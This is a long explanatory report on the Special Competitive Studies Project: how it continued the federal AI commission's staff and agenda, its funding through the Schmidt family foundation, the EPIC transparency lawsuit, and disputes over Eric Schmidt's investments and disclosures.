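# The launch, funding and independence of the Special Competitive Studies Project

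## How a federal AI commission became a private project

The Special Competitive Studies Project ("the project") is a privately funded American policy organization in Arlington, Virginia. It advises the US government on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies, mostly in the context of competition with China. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, announced it on 5 October 2021 and became its chair. Ylli Bajraktari (spelled "Yll" in some documents), a former Pentagon and White House official, became its chief executive.

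Four days earlier a temporary federal body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ("the commission"), had shut down. Schmidt had chaired it and Bajraktari had directed its staff. According to an 18 October 2021 report on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yll Bajraktari* page, the team behind the commission's 756-page final report would carry on, and Schmidt was committing his own money to the effort.

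The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, soon called the project a "privatized version of the AI Commission". *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project in April 2024, refers to Schmidt's "own private version of the commission". *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, prepared for a Senate forum in October 2023, makes a similar point in friendlier terms, saying that the project was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission. Hardly anyone disputes that the project continues the commission's work, but there is disagreement over whether it matters that this work now belongs to a private body with one very rich patron.

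### The commission and its end

Congress created the commission in 2018 through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. Its mandate, quoted in slides that NSCAI (2020) released under the Freedom of Information Act, was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs. The commission could only make recommendations to the President and Congress. According to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, it had up to $10 million in funding and a brief that also covered American competitiveness, ethical questions and the organization of the federal government.

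The commission had 15 members. The secretaries of defense and commerce chose some of them, and the senior Republicans and Democrats on the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees chose the others, according to a commission press release among the court exhibits of EPIC (2020). Members of Congress chose 12 in all. In a signing statement from the White House (2018), President Trump welcomed the commission but objected to lawmakers choosing its members, because it was part of the executive branch. Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, chose Schmidt, and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, chose Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

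The commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). However, VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Andrew Moore, the head of Google Cloud AI, abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 covers the technical foundations the Pentagon should have in place by 2025, and chapter 11 covers proposals for large new public spending on AI research.

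The report's 16 chapters fall into two parts, one on defending the country and one on winning a technology competition with China. The official page for NSCAI's *The Final Report* gives the commission's starting claim, that the government is unprepared to defend the United States in an era of AI. The commission's proposals include a new White House body for technology strategy and a chip industry at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. ExecutiveGov's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Discusses U.S. Preparedness for ‘AI Era’* (2021) highlights the largest figure, $32 billion a year for AI research and development by 2026, more than double the existing level. It also lists looser immigration rules for AI experts and a new university to train digital civil servants. The commission attached draft legislation that congressional offices could copy directly. That approach had worked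 before. By the commission's own count, which ExecutiveGov relayed in September 2021, the defense act for fiscal 2021 included more than 19 of its recommendations.

The commission then closed, as such bodies do. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines congressional commissions as temporary. The final report was originally due in October 2020. A section of the defense bill in U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019) proposed extending the commission, and it lasted until 1 October 2021. Its closure ended the jobs of the whole staff, so Bajraktari didn't leave a continuing public office to work for Schmidt.

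Bajraktari had by then spent about eleven years in government. SCSP's official biography, *Ylli Bajraktari*, starts in 2010 at the Department of Defense, where Bajraktari was country director for Afghanistan and later India in the policy office. Bajraktari then became special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held several positions under Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, and served as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security advisor. The next job was at the commission, where Bajraktari again worked for Robert Work, its vice chair.

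### The announcement of 5 October 2021

SCSP's launch release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), states the project's purpose as making recommendations that "strengthen America's long-term global competitiveness" as AI and other technologies change the country's security, economy and society. This purpose is broader than the commission's mandate, which centered on AI and national security.

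Schmidt gave partly personal reasons. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science, and he saw public service as a way of giving back. He had joined the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, five years earlier, and the commission two years after that. Both roles had convinced him that the United States had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". He argued that the government could not stay passive, "but it needs help". Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, compared the country's situation to the 1950s and warned that without deep analysis and urgent action "our destiny will be shaped for us".

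Four advisers joined Schmidt, and the release presents them as a bipartisan board of national security leaders:

- Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense and the commission's vice chair
- Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security advisor, whom Defense Daily's *Eric Schmidt to Helm National Artificial Intelligence/Emerging Technologies Project* credits as principal author of the 2017 National Security Strategy
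- Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy
- Mac Thornberry, by now out of Congress

Most of them had some earlier link to the commission or its director. Thornberry had appointed Schmidt to the commission. The commission thanked Schadlow in its final report as an outside contributor. Flournoy had once headed the Pentagon office where Bajraktari started. EPIC lists Work as one of the project's founders, apparently by mistake. The release lists him as an adviser, and Bajraktari's Senate statement names only Schmidt and Bajraktari as founders.

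The release mentions the commission only in Work's title and in Schmidt's account of past service. It does not mention that Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director, or that any of its staff were joining the project. Yet the press contact listed at the bottom, with a project job title and email address, is Tara Rigler, who had run the commission's communications.

Three weeks later, on 26 October, the advisers met in Arlington, where, according to SCSP (2021), staff briefed them on draft research plans for six panels: foreign policy, intelligence, defense, economy, society and future technology platforms. The staff probably did some of the preparation before 1 October to have all this ready, but this is an inference, as neither release gives a start date for the planning.

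### The Rockefeller model

Schmidt and Kissinger named the Special Studies Project of 1956 to 1960 as the precedent. Nelson Rockefeller conceived it while president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, his family's foundation, which paid for it. Kissinger, then teaching at Harvard, directed it. Panels of prominent people, among them the future secretary of state Dean Rusk and the physicist Edward Teller, worked on topics from military strategy to the economy and the democratic process. The military panel hurried its report out in January 1958, about three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The report called for a large arms buildup, made the front page of *The New York Times*, and influenced President Eisenhower's State of the Union address that month. The collected reports came out in 1961 as *Prospect for America*.

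Much of the comparison holds. A wealthy family's foundation funded each project, and both divided their work among panels and drew on former or future officials. Both also focused on a rival power. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Bajraktari recalled that Schmidt and Kissinger liked the older model for its "focus on a competitor". The patron's personal involvement also has a parallel, since Laurance Rockefeller, Nelson's brother, sat on the earlier project's military panel.

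The comparison with the Rockefeller study fails on origins. Rockefeller and Kissinger recruited their own people for a new study, whereas Schmidt's project took over the leadership and much of the program of a federal AI commission that Congress had set up in 2018 and that had closed four days before the project's launch. On the project's own site, SCSP's *What We Do* lists both the Rockefeller study and the commission as forerunners, and describes the project as widening the commission's work "beyond AI" and beyond national security.

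### Who moved

The *Staff List* appended to NSCAI's final report has five people under "Executive Staff". All five joined the project, as did both members of the commission's legislative affairs office. The SCSP job titles below come from its team page as of March 2025.

| Name | Post at the commission | Post at the project |
|---|---|---|
| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director | President and chief executive |
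| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Executive vice president and chief operating officer |
| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations and designated federal officer | Vice president and chief of staff |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director |
| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy, communications and engagements | Senior director of communications and public affairs |
| Brandon McKee | Legislative affairs | Senior director of government affairs |
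| Jenilee Keefe Singer | Legislative affairs | Senior director of government affairs |

Ponmakha was the commission's designated federal officer, the government employee in charge of an advisory body's meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act requires federal advisory bodies to work openly and under official supervision. The officer calls or approves the meetings, approves the agenda, attends, and can adjourn if the public interest requires it. According to SCSP's *Angela Arriola Ponmakha*, Ponmakha made sure that the commission complied with the act. Gable had held the same position at the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired. Gable has thus been a senior manager at three bodies under Schmidt, two federal and one private. The private one has no designated federal officer because the act doesn't cover it.

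According to the Tech Transparency Project, "at least a dozen" others moved from the commission to SCSP. Sixteen people on the commission's staff and intern lists also appear on SCSP's March 2025 team page, making up about a third of its 47 staff at the time. Four of the 16 seem to have held other jobs in between. P.J. Maykish, for instance, who had directed classified research for the commission, first went to the National Security Council. The biographies of the other twelve show no job in between, which is consistent with the watchdog's count. Another version of SCSP's team page lists four more people from the commission as current or former research assistants, three of them former interns. Justin Lynch, a commission researcher, was also speaking for SCSP by October 2022, in Project for Media and National Security's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022). This brings the total to at least 21 of the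 67 people on the commission's lists. Because these matches come from web pages from different years, they can't show how many people started in October 2021.

The commissioners mostly returned to their companies and institutions, but seven of the 15 named in NSCAI's *Final Report* kept a tie to SCSP. Schmidt and Work were two of them, and SCSP's *Who We Are* lists the other five as current or former expert advisers: Horvitz, Moore, Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby and José-Marie Griffiths. Lirijon Kadriu designed the logos of both organizations.

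The project took on the commission's agenda as well as its people. In a Senate statement two years into the project, Bajraktari asked for $32 billion for non-defense AI research "as recommended by NSCAI" (the commission) and for a national computing resource for researchers, again crediting the commission. A proposed White House council on technology competitiveness closely resembles the body that the commission had urged in chapter 9. McKee and Keefe Singer, who had handled the commission's relations with Congress, now handled the project's. The Global Emerging Technology Summit, where Schmidt spoke as commission chair in July 2021 (pictured in DefenseScoop's *Eric Schmidt*), became a project event under the same name, and six senators spoke at the 2023 summit.

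Schmidt could not take the commission's public standing with him. Congress had told the commission to report to Congress and the President, but nobody in government had asked the project for anything. Elected officials from both parties had appointed most of the commission's members but had no say in choosing the project's advisers. The Schmidt Fund, the private foundation of Schmidt and his wife Wendy, replaced the public appropriation. "Privatized" is thus a fair word for what happened to the staff and the program, but it fits the legal facts less well, because Congress let its commission expire on schedule and Schmidt needed no permission to start a nonprofit.

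The project also has no closing date, unlike the commission. It describes the years to 2030 as the critical window for the competition it studies, but does not tie its own closing to that date. In the summer of 2026, almost five years after the commission ended, 14 people from the commission's staff and intern lists were still working at the project.

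## Who pays for the project and who controls it

The project's money comes from Eric and Wendy Schmidt through their private foundation, the Schmidt Fund. A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity usually funded by one donor or family, whereas a public charity raises money more widely. Donors to either kind can deduct their gifts from taxable income, so taxpayers indirectly cover part of the cost. Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a tax on investment income (1.39% in 2021), must spend about 5% of their investment assets on charitable purposes each year, and may not do most kinds of business with their donors and managers. They must also publish a yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, which lists officers, pay, spending and grants.

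### A company inside a foundation

The footer of a 2022 copy of SCSP's launch release describes SCSP as a private foundation and a "subsidiary of Schmidt Innovation Fund", apparently shorthand for the Schmidt Fund. A privacy notice from SCSP (2022) gives the legal name as Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project, LLC. US tax law by default treats a limited liability company (LLC) with a single owner as part of that owner, which would explain why the Fund reports the project's staff as its own officers and employees. The couple's science funder, Schmidt Sciences, LLC, has the same structure. Its *FAQs* page describes it as a subsidiary of the Fund and gives the Fund's tax number.

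The owner of an LLC can normally choose its managers, set its budget and close it down. Any exceptions would be in the operating agreement, which an LLC does not have to publish, so the exact division of powers at the project is unknown. The Fund's directors most likely had the final say. In 2021 the three directors were Eric Schmidt (also president), Wendy Schmidt and Eric Braverman. Braverman worked full time for $580,800, while the Schmidts took no pay and reported an average of one hour a week each. Braverman left in August 2023, and the 2024 list of officers shows only the Schmidts as directors.

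In a disclosure form for a House hearing, Schmidt (2023) listed directorships at both the project and the Fund. He could therefore take part in both the project's decisions to ask for money and the Fund's decisions to grant it.

The four advisers named at the launch have a much weaker position. SCSP's team page calls them a Board of Advisors, and none of them appears among the Fund's directors or officers from 2021 to 2024, although the launch release said they would join Schmidt "to lead the effort". No public document gives them a vote on the budget, the chief executive or whether the project continues. They can give advice, and they could embarrass the project by resigning, but all four were still on the advisory board in 2026.

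### The 2021 return, from donor to payroll

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) covers calendar year 2021, when the project started. The Fund received $359.5 million in contributions that year and ended it with about $1.72 billion in assets. The return lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the only managers who had ever given more than 2% of the Fund's contributions. *Risk Capital in Action*, a profile of the couple's giving, cites a Chronicle of Philanthropy analysis that puts their gifts to the Fund in 2021 at $358.5 million. If that is right, they gave almost all of the contributions the Fund received that year.

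The Fund spent $2,046,073 on the project, about 3% of its total charitable spending of $60.2 million. The project was the second-largest program the Fund ran directly. Rise, a talent program for teenagers, cost five times as much.

Bajraktari is listed among the officers as "Chief Executive Officer - SSCSP", working 40 hours a week, with pay of $176,125. Three of the Fund's five highest-paid employees below officer level also worked for the project: Michael Gable ($160,966), Angela Ponmakha ($82,197) and Tara Rigler ($66,250). Together the four received $485,538, equal to almost a quarter of what the project spent.

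These sums do not show when anyone started, because the return gives neither start dates nor a breakdown of the pay. Ponmakha and Rigler earned a little under a quarter of their 2022 pay, about what three months of work would bring. Bajraktari earned 30% and Gable 40%. Their higher shares could reflect an earlier start, a signing bonus or a higher initial salary.

### Spending and pay after the first year

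The news organization ProPublica publishes data from nonprofits' tax returns. The pay figures for later years come from ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* and leave out benefits.

| Name | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ylli Bajraktari | $176,125 | $579,500 | $341,718 (through May) | $0 |
| Michael Gable | $160,966 | $407,000 | $463,500 | $418,971 |
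| Angela Ponmakha | $82,197 | $362,700 | $411,500 | $371,658 |
| Tara Rigler | $66,250 | $304,750 | $342,525 | not listed |

In 2023, the Fund's five highest-paid employees below officer level all worked for the project. They included P.J. Maykish and Joe Wang, both former commission staff.

The Fund still listed Bajraktari as the project's chief executive in 2024, so the zero salary for that year doesn't mean that Bajraktari had left. Another Schmidt entity may have taken over the salary in the middle of 2023, but no other payer appears in the officers' list.

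Granted AI, a grant database, lists the project's total spending as $13.4 million without stating the year. The year is almost certainly 2022, the project's first full year. The same profile lists Bajraktari's pay as $580,000, which is the 2022 figure rounded, and the other officers' pay also matches 2022. Intellispect, another database, lists the same four programs as Granted AI under tax year 2022. The $13.4 million is more than the $10 million the commission could draw on when its members were named.

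The Schmidts may have spent even more than this on the project's work. In 2022 the Fund gave $200,000 to the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, according to Intellispect, partly for the project's Global Emerging Technology Summit. The boundaries between the Fund's programs have also shifted. In 2021 the International Strategy Forum, a fellowship for young foreign policy and technology specialists, was a separate program costing $1.3 million, but by 2026 a member of the project's staff was supporting it. Yearly totals for the project may therefore cover different activities.

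The Fund does not report how many people work for the project. In 2021, it had 11 employees below officer level who earned more than $50,000, across all its programs. The project's team page listed 47 staff in March 2025 and at least 36 in 2026.

### A possible move to another Schmidt entity

Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a May 2026 listing on an events site, describes the project as a subsidiary of "The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation", though still funded through the Schmidt Fund. An operating foundation is a private foundation that mainly runs its own programs instead of giving grants. Under the income test on Form 990-PF, it must spend directly on those programs at least 85% of its adjusted net income or of 5% of its investment assets, whichever is lower. It is exempt from the penalty tax for paying out too little. The Schmidt Fund did not claim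 this status in 2021.

The project's job advertisements support the same conclusion. An early one, *Research and Analysis Assistant*, uses the phrase "private foundation", while *Director of Operations* (2025) and *Associate Director of Technology Leadership (Robotics)* (2026) both use "private operating foundation". However, the Fund was still paying Gable and Ponmakha in 2024. A move in 2025 would fit all of these facts, but the only evidence for it is a third-party listing and the changed phrase in the job advertisements. A tax return from the operating foundation that included the project's staff would settle the matter.

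Such a move would probably affect disclosure more than control. If the Schmidts also direct the operating foundation, as its name suggests, the same people would be in charge, but the project's salaries and spending would appear on a different tax return.

### Money from outside the family

The Fund has at least one outside donor. Granted AI lists a $2 million grant from the Mastercard Impact Fund in 2023, marked only "discretionary". Nothing connects this money to the project, which was one of many programs at the Fund.

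Sponsorship is the more likely route for outside money, since the project runs large public events, including a technology exhibition called the AI+ Expo. The Fund's published totals can't show how much sponsors paid, if anything. A sponsor's payment could count as a contribution, in which case it couldn't be distinguished from the rest of the $255.3 million that the Fund received in 2024. It could also count as other income, which came to $831,522 that year for the whole Fund. It is therefore unclear whether the project depends on anyone besides the Schmidts, though any sponsor would have to pay a great deal to match a budget the size of 2022's.

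### The rules on self-dealing

The tax code bars most transactions between a private foundation and its "disqualified persons", a group that includes its main donors, its managers, their families and companies they largely own. The ban covers many deals even on fair terms, and breaking it leads to penalty taxes. Form 990-PF asks about six kinds of transaction:

- selling, exchanging or leasing property
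- lending or borrowing money
- providing or accepting goods, services or facilities
- paying compensation or expenses
- transferring income or assets
- agreeing to pay money or property to a government official

For 2021, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation answered yes to the questions about services and compensation, and no to the other four. It said all of these transactions fell within legal exceptions, such as the one allowing reasonable pay for work that a foundation needs. The Fund did not have to identify the payments behind each yes, but it did report $2.35 million for legal, investment, accounting and other services from Hillspire, a company where Schmidt was a director, officer or adviser, according to his House disclosure.

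The form's question about government officials matters here because the project's first managers came straight from a federal body. The form makes an exception when a foundation agrees to employ an official after government service and that service ends within 90 days of the agreement. In that case, the foundation is supposed to answer no. For someone who stayed until the commission closed on 1 October 2021, the exception would cover an agreement made from about 3 July onward.

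The Fund could therefore have answered "no" for several reasons. It may have made no agreement with anyone still in government, or it may have made one within the 90 days. The people it hired may also not have been "government officials" under the tax code, whose definition excludes many public employees. The answer is not evidence of a violation, and it doesn't show when Schmidt and the commission's staff first discussed jobs.

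The rules are also limited to keeping insiders from taking a charity's money. They do not cover whether the charity's policy advice would benefit its donor's investments.

### Relying on one donor

The first argument for a single donor is speed. Schmidt could launch the project within days of the commission's closing, and it spent $2 million by the end of the year. A group that first had to raise money from several foundations would probably have lost some of the commission's staff to other jobs. The quick start was a large benefit for people who thought the commission's work was urgent and unfinished.

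The money also held steady in 2022, when the Fund's assets fell by 35% to $1.12 billion but the project grew to $13.4 million. That was about 1.2% of the Fund's assets, well below the roughly 5% that the Fund must pay out each year. The project does not need yearly approval from Congress, so it can criticize an administration without risking its budget.

But the same arrangement leaves the project without protection if Schmidt loses interest or disagrees with its findings. Congress paid for the commission, and no single patron chose its members. Schmidt is both the project's chair and its donor, so the staff have good reason to know his views before they write anything. Those views could shape the choice of topics without an order from him. The filings do not show that this has happened, but a tax return would not record that kind of influence.

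Rich donors can also support an organization without owning it. Convergent Research, which sets up focused science projects, was another program inside the Fund in 2021, and its chief executive appeared on the Fund's list of officers with Bajraktari. By 2023 the chief executive was no longer on the list, and the Fund made a $15.8 million grant to Convergent Research Inc, apparently the same organization, now a separate legal entity. A grantee that receives that much still depends heavily on its donor, but it can have directors the donor did not choose and can look for other money if the grants stop. Once the project was running, the Schmidts could have set it up the same way without slowing it much, but as of 2024 its managers were still on the Fund's payroll.

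## Disclosure rules and the dispute over Schmidt's investments

The federal ethics rules that applied to Schmidt as the commission's chair covered conflicts between advice and investments, which the tax rules on foundations do not cover. Two openness laws also let outsiders see some of the commission's work.

### The rules that bound the commission

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972, requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, open them to the public, and keep its papers available for inspection for as long as it exists. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for records it already holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*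 (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described FOIA as backward-looking and FACA as forward-looking, because a committee under FACA must publish its papers even if nobody has asked for them.

As chair, Schmidt was a special government employee, a category for part-time or temporary federal advisers. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat, summarized how the Pentagon applies ethics rules to such advisers in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Advisers report their financial interests and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that could affect those interests. An adviser who takes part anyway risks up to five years in prison or a civil penalty, which in 2022 could reach $110,107 per violation.

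These rules leave two large gaps. Part-time advisers usually disclose their holdings to ethics officials in confidential reports, so the public does not see them. Federal regulations also define a "particular matter" narrowly, to include contracts and rules for a single industry but not broad policy affecting many different interests. An adviser with AI investments could therefore probably vote for more federal research spending in general, but not help choose which company gets a contract. A report devoted to one technology falls between those cases.

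### EPIC's lawsuit

The commission at first followed neither openness law. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote to the Defense Department on 22 February 2019 asking for the commission's records, its initial report and access to its meetings. The department acknowledged the request but said "unusual circumstances" prevented it from answering by the legal deadline. On 11 September EPIC sent a similar request to the commission itself, and 16 days later it sued. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named the commission, its senior officers Schmidt and Bajraktari, and the department. By EPIC's count, the commission had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public.

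Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order in October because EPIC had not shown irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that EPIC's FOIA request was the commission's first, and that the commission had no system for handling one.

Government lawyers argued that FOIA, which covers only agencies, did not apply because the commission had no "substantial independent authority". They also argued that treating it as part of the executive branch would raise constitutional problems, since members of Congress had chosen most of the commissioners and the President did not control it. McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, rejected these arguments on 3 December, mainly because of the wording of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to create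 the commission. The same defense act expressly exempted another temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, but did not exempt the AI commission.

The government then used the court's ruling that the commission was an agency to argue that it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. Courts had said in several earlier decisions that a body cannot be both. McFadden found that those decisions concerned an older, narrower definition of "agency", which the commission did not meet because it could only make recommendations. As a fallback, the government cited FACA's exemption for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the commissioners were temporary, had other jobs and met irregularly.

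The lawyers also complained about the burden of following both laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held on 1 June 2020 that Congress could impose both. It ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. EPIC lost three related claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how agencies act, but this did not affect the order.

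The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020), sixteen months after its members first met as a full commission. The public could therefore follow the meetings that led to the final report of March 2021, but not those that led to the interim report of November 2019. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), less than three months before the commission closed.

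The commission released records to EPIC in at least 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. According to EPIC, they include meeting materials, working group papers, a draft report, and emails of Schmidt and four other commissioners, all from large technology companies. One internal report described China's use of AI surveillance as "draconian", but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI.

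The November 2020 batch revealed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis by an EPIC lawyer, the government withheld the entire form, which was far longer than those of the other commissioners. The length mostly reflects the number of Schmidt's holdings. Withholding the form was probably routine, since such reports are usually confidential. But outsiders who could read some of Schmidt's emails as chair still had no official list of holdings to compare with the commission's proposals.

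### Warren's letter to the Pentagon

In October 2022, a year after the commission had closed, news reports by Eamon Javers of CNBC and Kate Kaye of Protocol, a technology news site, filled part of this gap. Warren drew on both in her letter of 13 December. She argued that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission's recommendations could send public money to companies in which he and his partners had invested.

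According to the letter, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Warren took the figure from Protocol and did not say how much of the money was Schmidt's own. The letter then turns to three companies:

- **Rebellion Defense**, a military software company, received money from Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm. The Air Force selected it for contracts worth "up to $950 million" on a system for sharing battlefield data.
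- **Duality Technologies**, also backed by Innovation Endeavors, won contracts from DARPA while Schmidt still chaired the commission.
- **Beacon**, a logistics company that uses AI, received a personal investment from Schmidt. He disclosed it to the government, but the public learned of its connection to his advisory work only from the CNBC report.

The $950 million is the most the Air Force could order under the contract. The Air Force could have paid Rebellion far less, but Warren gave no figure for the payments.

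To show that the commission's advice affected government spending, Warren cited a Senate defense bill with an extra $75 million for carrying out its recommendations. That is a small fraction of the $32 billion a year the commission had asked for. Schmidt himself had claimed a much larger effect, saying that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Neither figure is evidence that any of the money reached a company he had invested in.

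Ethics officials knew about Beacon, so the complaint about it is that the public was not told. Schmidt's disclosure form is not public, so nobody outside government can tell whether he reported his holdings in Rebellion and Duality. Warren asked Austin whether the Pentagon had received any disclosure of Innovation Endeavors' investments in its contractors. Nothing in the letter shows that Schmidt hid an investment from ethics officials.

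Evidence that an investment changed the commission's advice is weaker still. Strong evidence would be something like a recommendation drafted to suit one company, or an email connecting a holding to a proposal. Schmidt had one vote among 15, and he had called for more federal science funding in a 2017 op-ed, before the commission existed. The op-ed makes it harder to argue that the commission's spending proposals were designed around his portfolio, though it doesn't rule out self-interest, since he may already have held AI investments by then.

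Critics can reasonably reply that this standard of proof is too high for ethics rules. Recusal exists so that nobody has to determine an adviser's motives. Horvitz and Moore, for example, had abstained on two chapters of the final report. Warren's ten questions included whether Schmidt had recused himself from anything or received a waiver.

Warren asked the Pentagon for answers by 17 January 2023, but it does not appear to have published any. A July 2023 release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) mentions the letter but not a reply. The Pentagon ran the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired, but it may not have had the commission's ethics files. McFadden noted that the commission was not part of the Defense Department, although its $10 million came from the department's budget.

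The Tech Transparency Project's July 2023 investigation, *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, quotes a spokesperson for Schmidt, who said that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties. That statement is compatible with every fact in Warren's letter, because the required disclosure was confidential.

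No court, inspector general or ethics office is publicly known to have found that Schmidt broke a conflict-of-interest rule. The one official finding of noncompliance, McFadden's ruling on FACA, concerned the commission's closed meetings and unpublished records, not anyone's investments.

### The Chinese investment and the 2019 trip

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project reported a different kind of conflict. The Schmidt Fund's tax filings showed that in 2019 it had put almost $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd, a vehicle that pools investors' money and passes it to a fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The Fund's latest return at the time showed that it still had more than $16 million in the vehicle. Hillhouse had backed many Chinese AI companies and set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also led a $55 million investment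 in Yitu, whose facial recognition technology China's Ministry of Public Security uses. The commission's own final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing the competition the West faced.

The filings are good evidence of the investment, but the watchdog's suggestion that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding the project is weakly supported. A stake of $16 million equals about 1% of the Fund's assets at the end of 2021, and most of the money the Fund received that year came from the Schmidts.

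The stake also gives the donor's foundation an interest opposite to the one Warren described. More US public money for AI could help Schmidt's American companies, while tougher US policy toward China could hurt a fund invested there. If the stake had influenced Schmidt's advice, it would presumably have made him milder on China. He publicly warned about China instead, so the holding is better evidence that he was inconsistent than that he gave advice for profit.

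The watchdog's second finding concerns federal staff time. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' philanthropic venture, emailed a research director at the commission, copying Bajraktari, about people whom Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". The director was "happy to help out", and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a page on interesting companies in Beijing. Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission's interim report. Over the next few days he met Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese AI, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister.

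Justice Department guidance bars special government employees from having subordinates do private work on official time. In the emails, a commission official agreed to help with a trip described as personal, which raises an ethics question. The names of the people given tasks are blacked out, so it is unclear from the emails how much work commission staff did. The project declined to comment on the watchdog's findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

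### Which duties ended in October 2021

The Tech Transparency Project got those emails through the Freedom of Information Act. A similar request for emails between the Special Competitive Studies Project's staff and Schmidt's private office would have no legal basis today.

| Duty | Commission | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Announce meetings and open them to the public | Yes, under FACA | No |
| Make working papers available | Yes, under FACA | No |
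| Answer records requests | Yes, under FOIA | No |
| Report leaders' investments to federal ethics officials | Yes, usually in confidence | No |
| Stay out of matters affecting one's own finances | Yes, with criminal penalties | No comparable federal duty |
| Appear in a public foundation tax return | No | Yes, through its parent foundation |
| File a House disclosure form as a nongovernmental witness | No | Yes, when testifying |

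The project falls outside FACA's definition of an advisory committee. To meet that definition, a group must have been established by a statute, the President or an agency, or the President or an agency must "utilize" it to get advice. The Supreme Court read "utilize" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), holding that FACA did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about possible judges. A private group would normally come under the law only if an agency set it up or effectively ran it. Nothing public suggests that an agency set up or effectively runs the project.

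There are good reasons for the narrow reading. Thousands of private groups offer the government advice, and most could not operate if every meeting had to be public. The project is also free to publish its donors' relevant investments. Warren's proposed remedies would not change the project's position. The provisions cited in the letter would require agencies to post ethics and recusal information about federal advisers, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff.

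FOIA still covers the project's correspondence with federal agencies, because agencies must search their own files, including messages from outside groups. The Tech Transparency Project used public records requests to obtain emails between the White House science office and people connected with Schmidt. Congress is not subject to FOIA, so messages to lawmakers' offices stay private unless someone chooses to release them.

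Private advocacy requires even less disclosure. In July 2022, nine months after the commission closed, *The Wall Street Journal* printed a letter from Schmidt calling a bill to subsidize the US chip industry "vital". According to the watchdog, he mentioned no financial interest in the bill. The Schmidt Family Foundation, another of the couple's charities, held shares in Nvidia, Micron and other chip companies. No federal ethics rule required him to mention such holdings, because he was writing as a private citizen.

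Testimony to the House leaves a better record, because witnesses who do not represent a government must file a "Truth in Testimony" form, which the House publishes no later than a day after they appear. Schmidt, the project's chair, completed his form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, on 15 May 2023 to testify for the project before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He listed posts as a director, officer or adviser at Hillspire, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics, several charities and Rebellion Defense, a military AI contractor.

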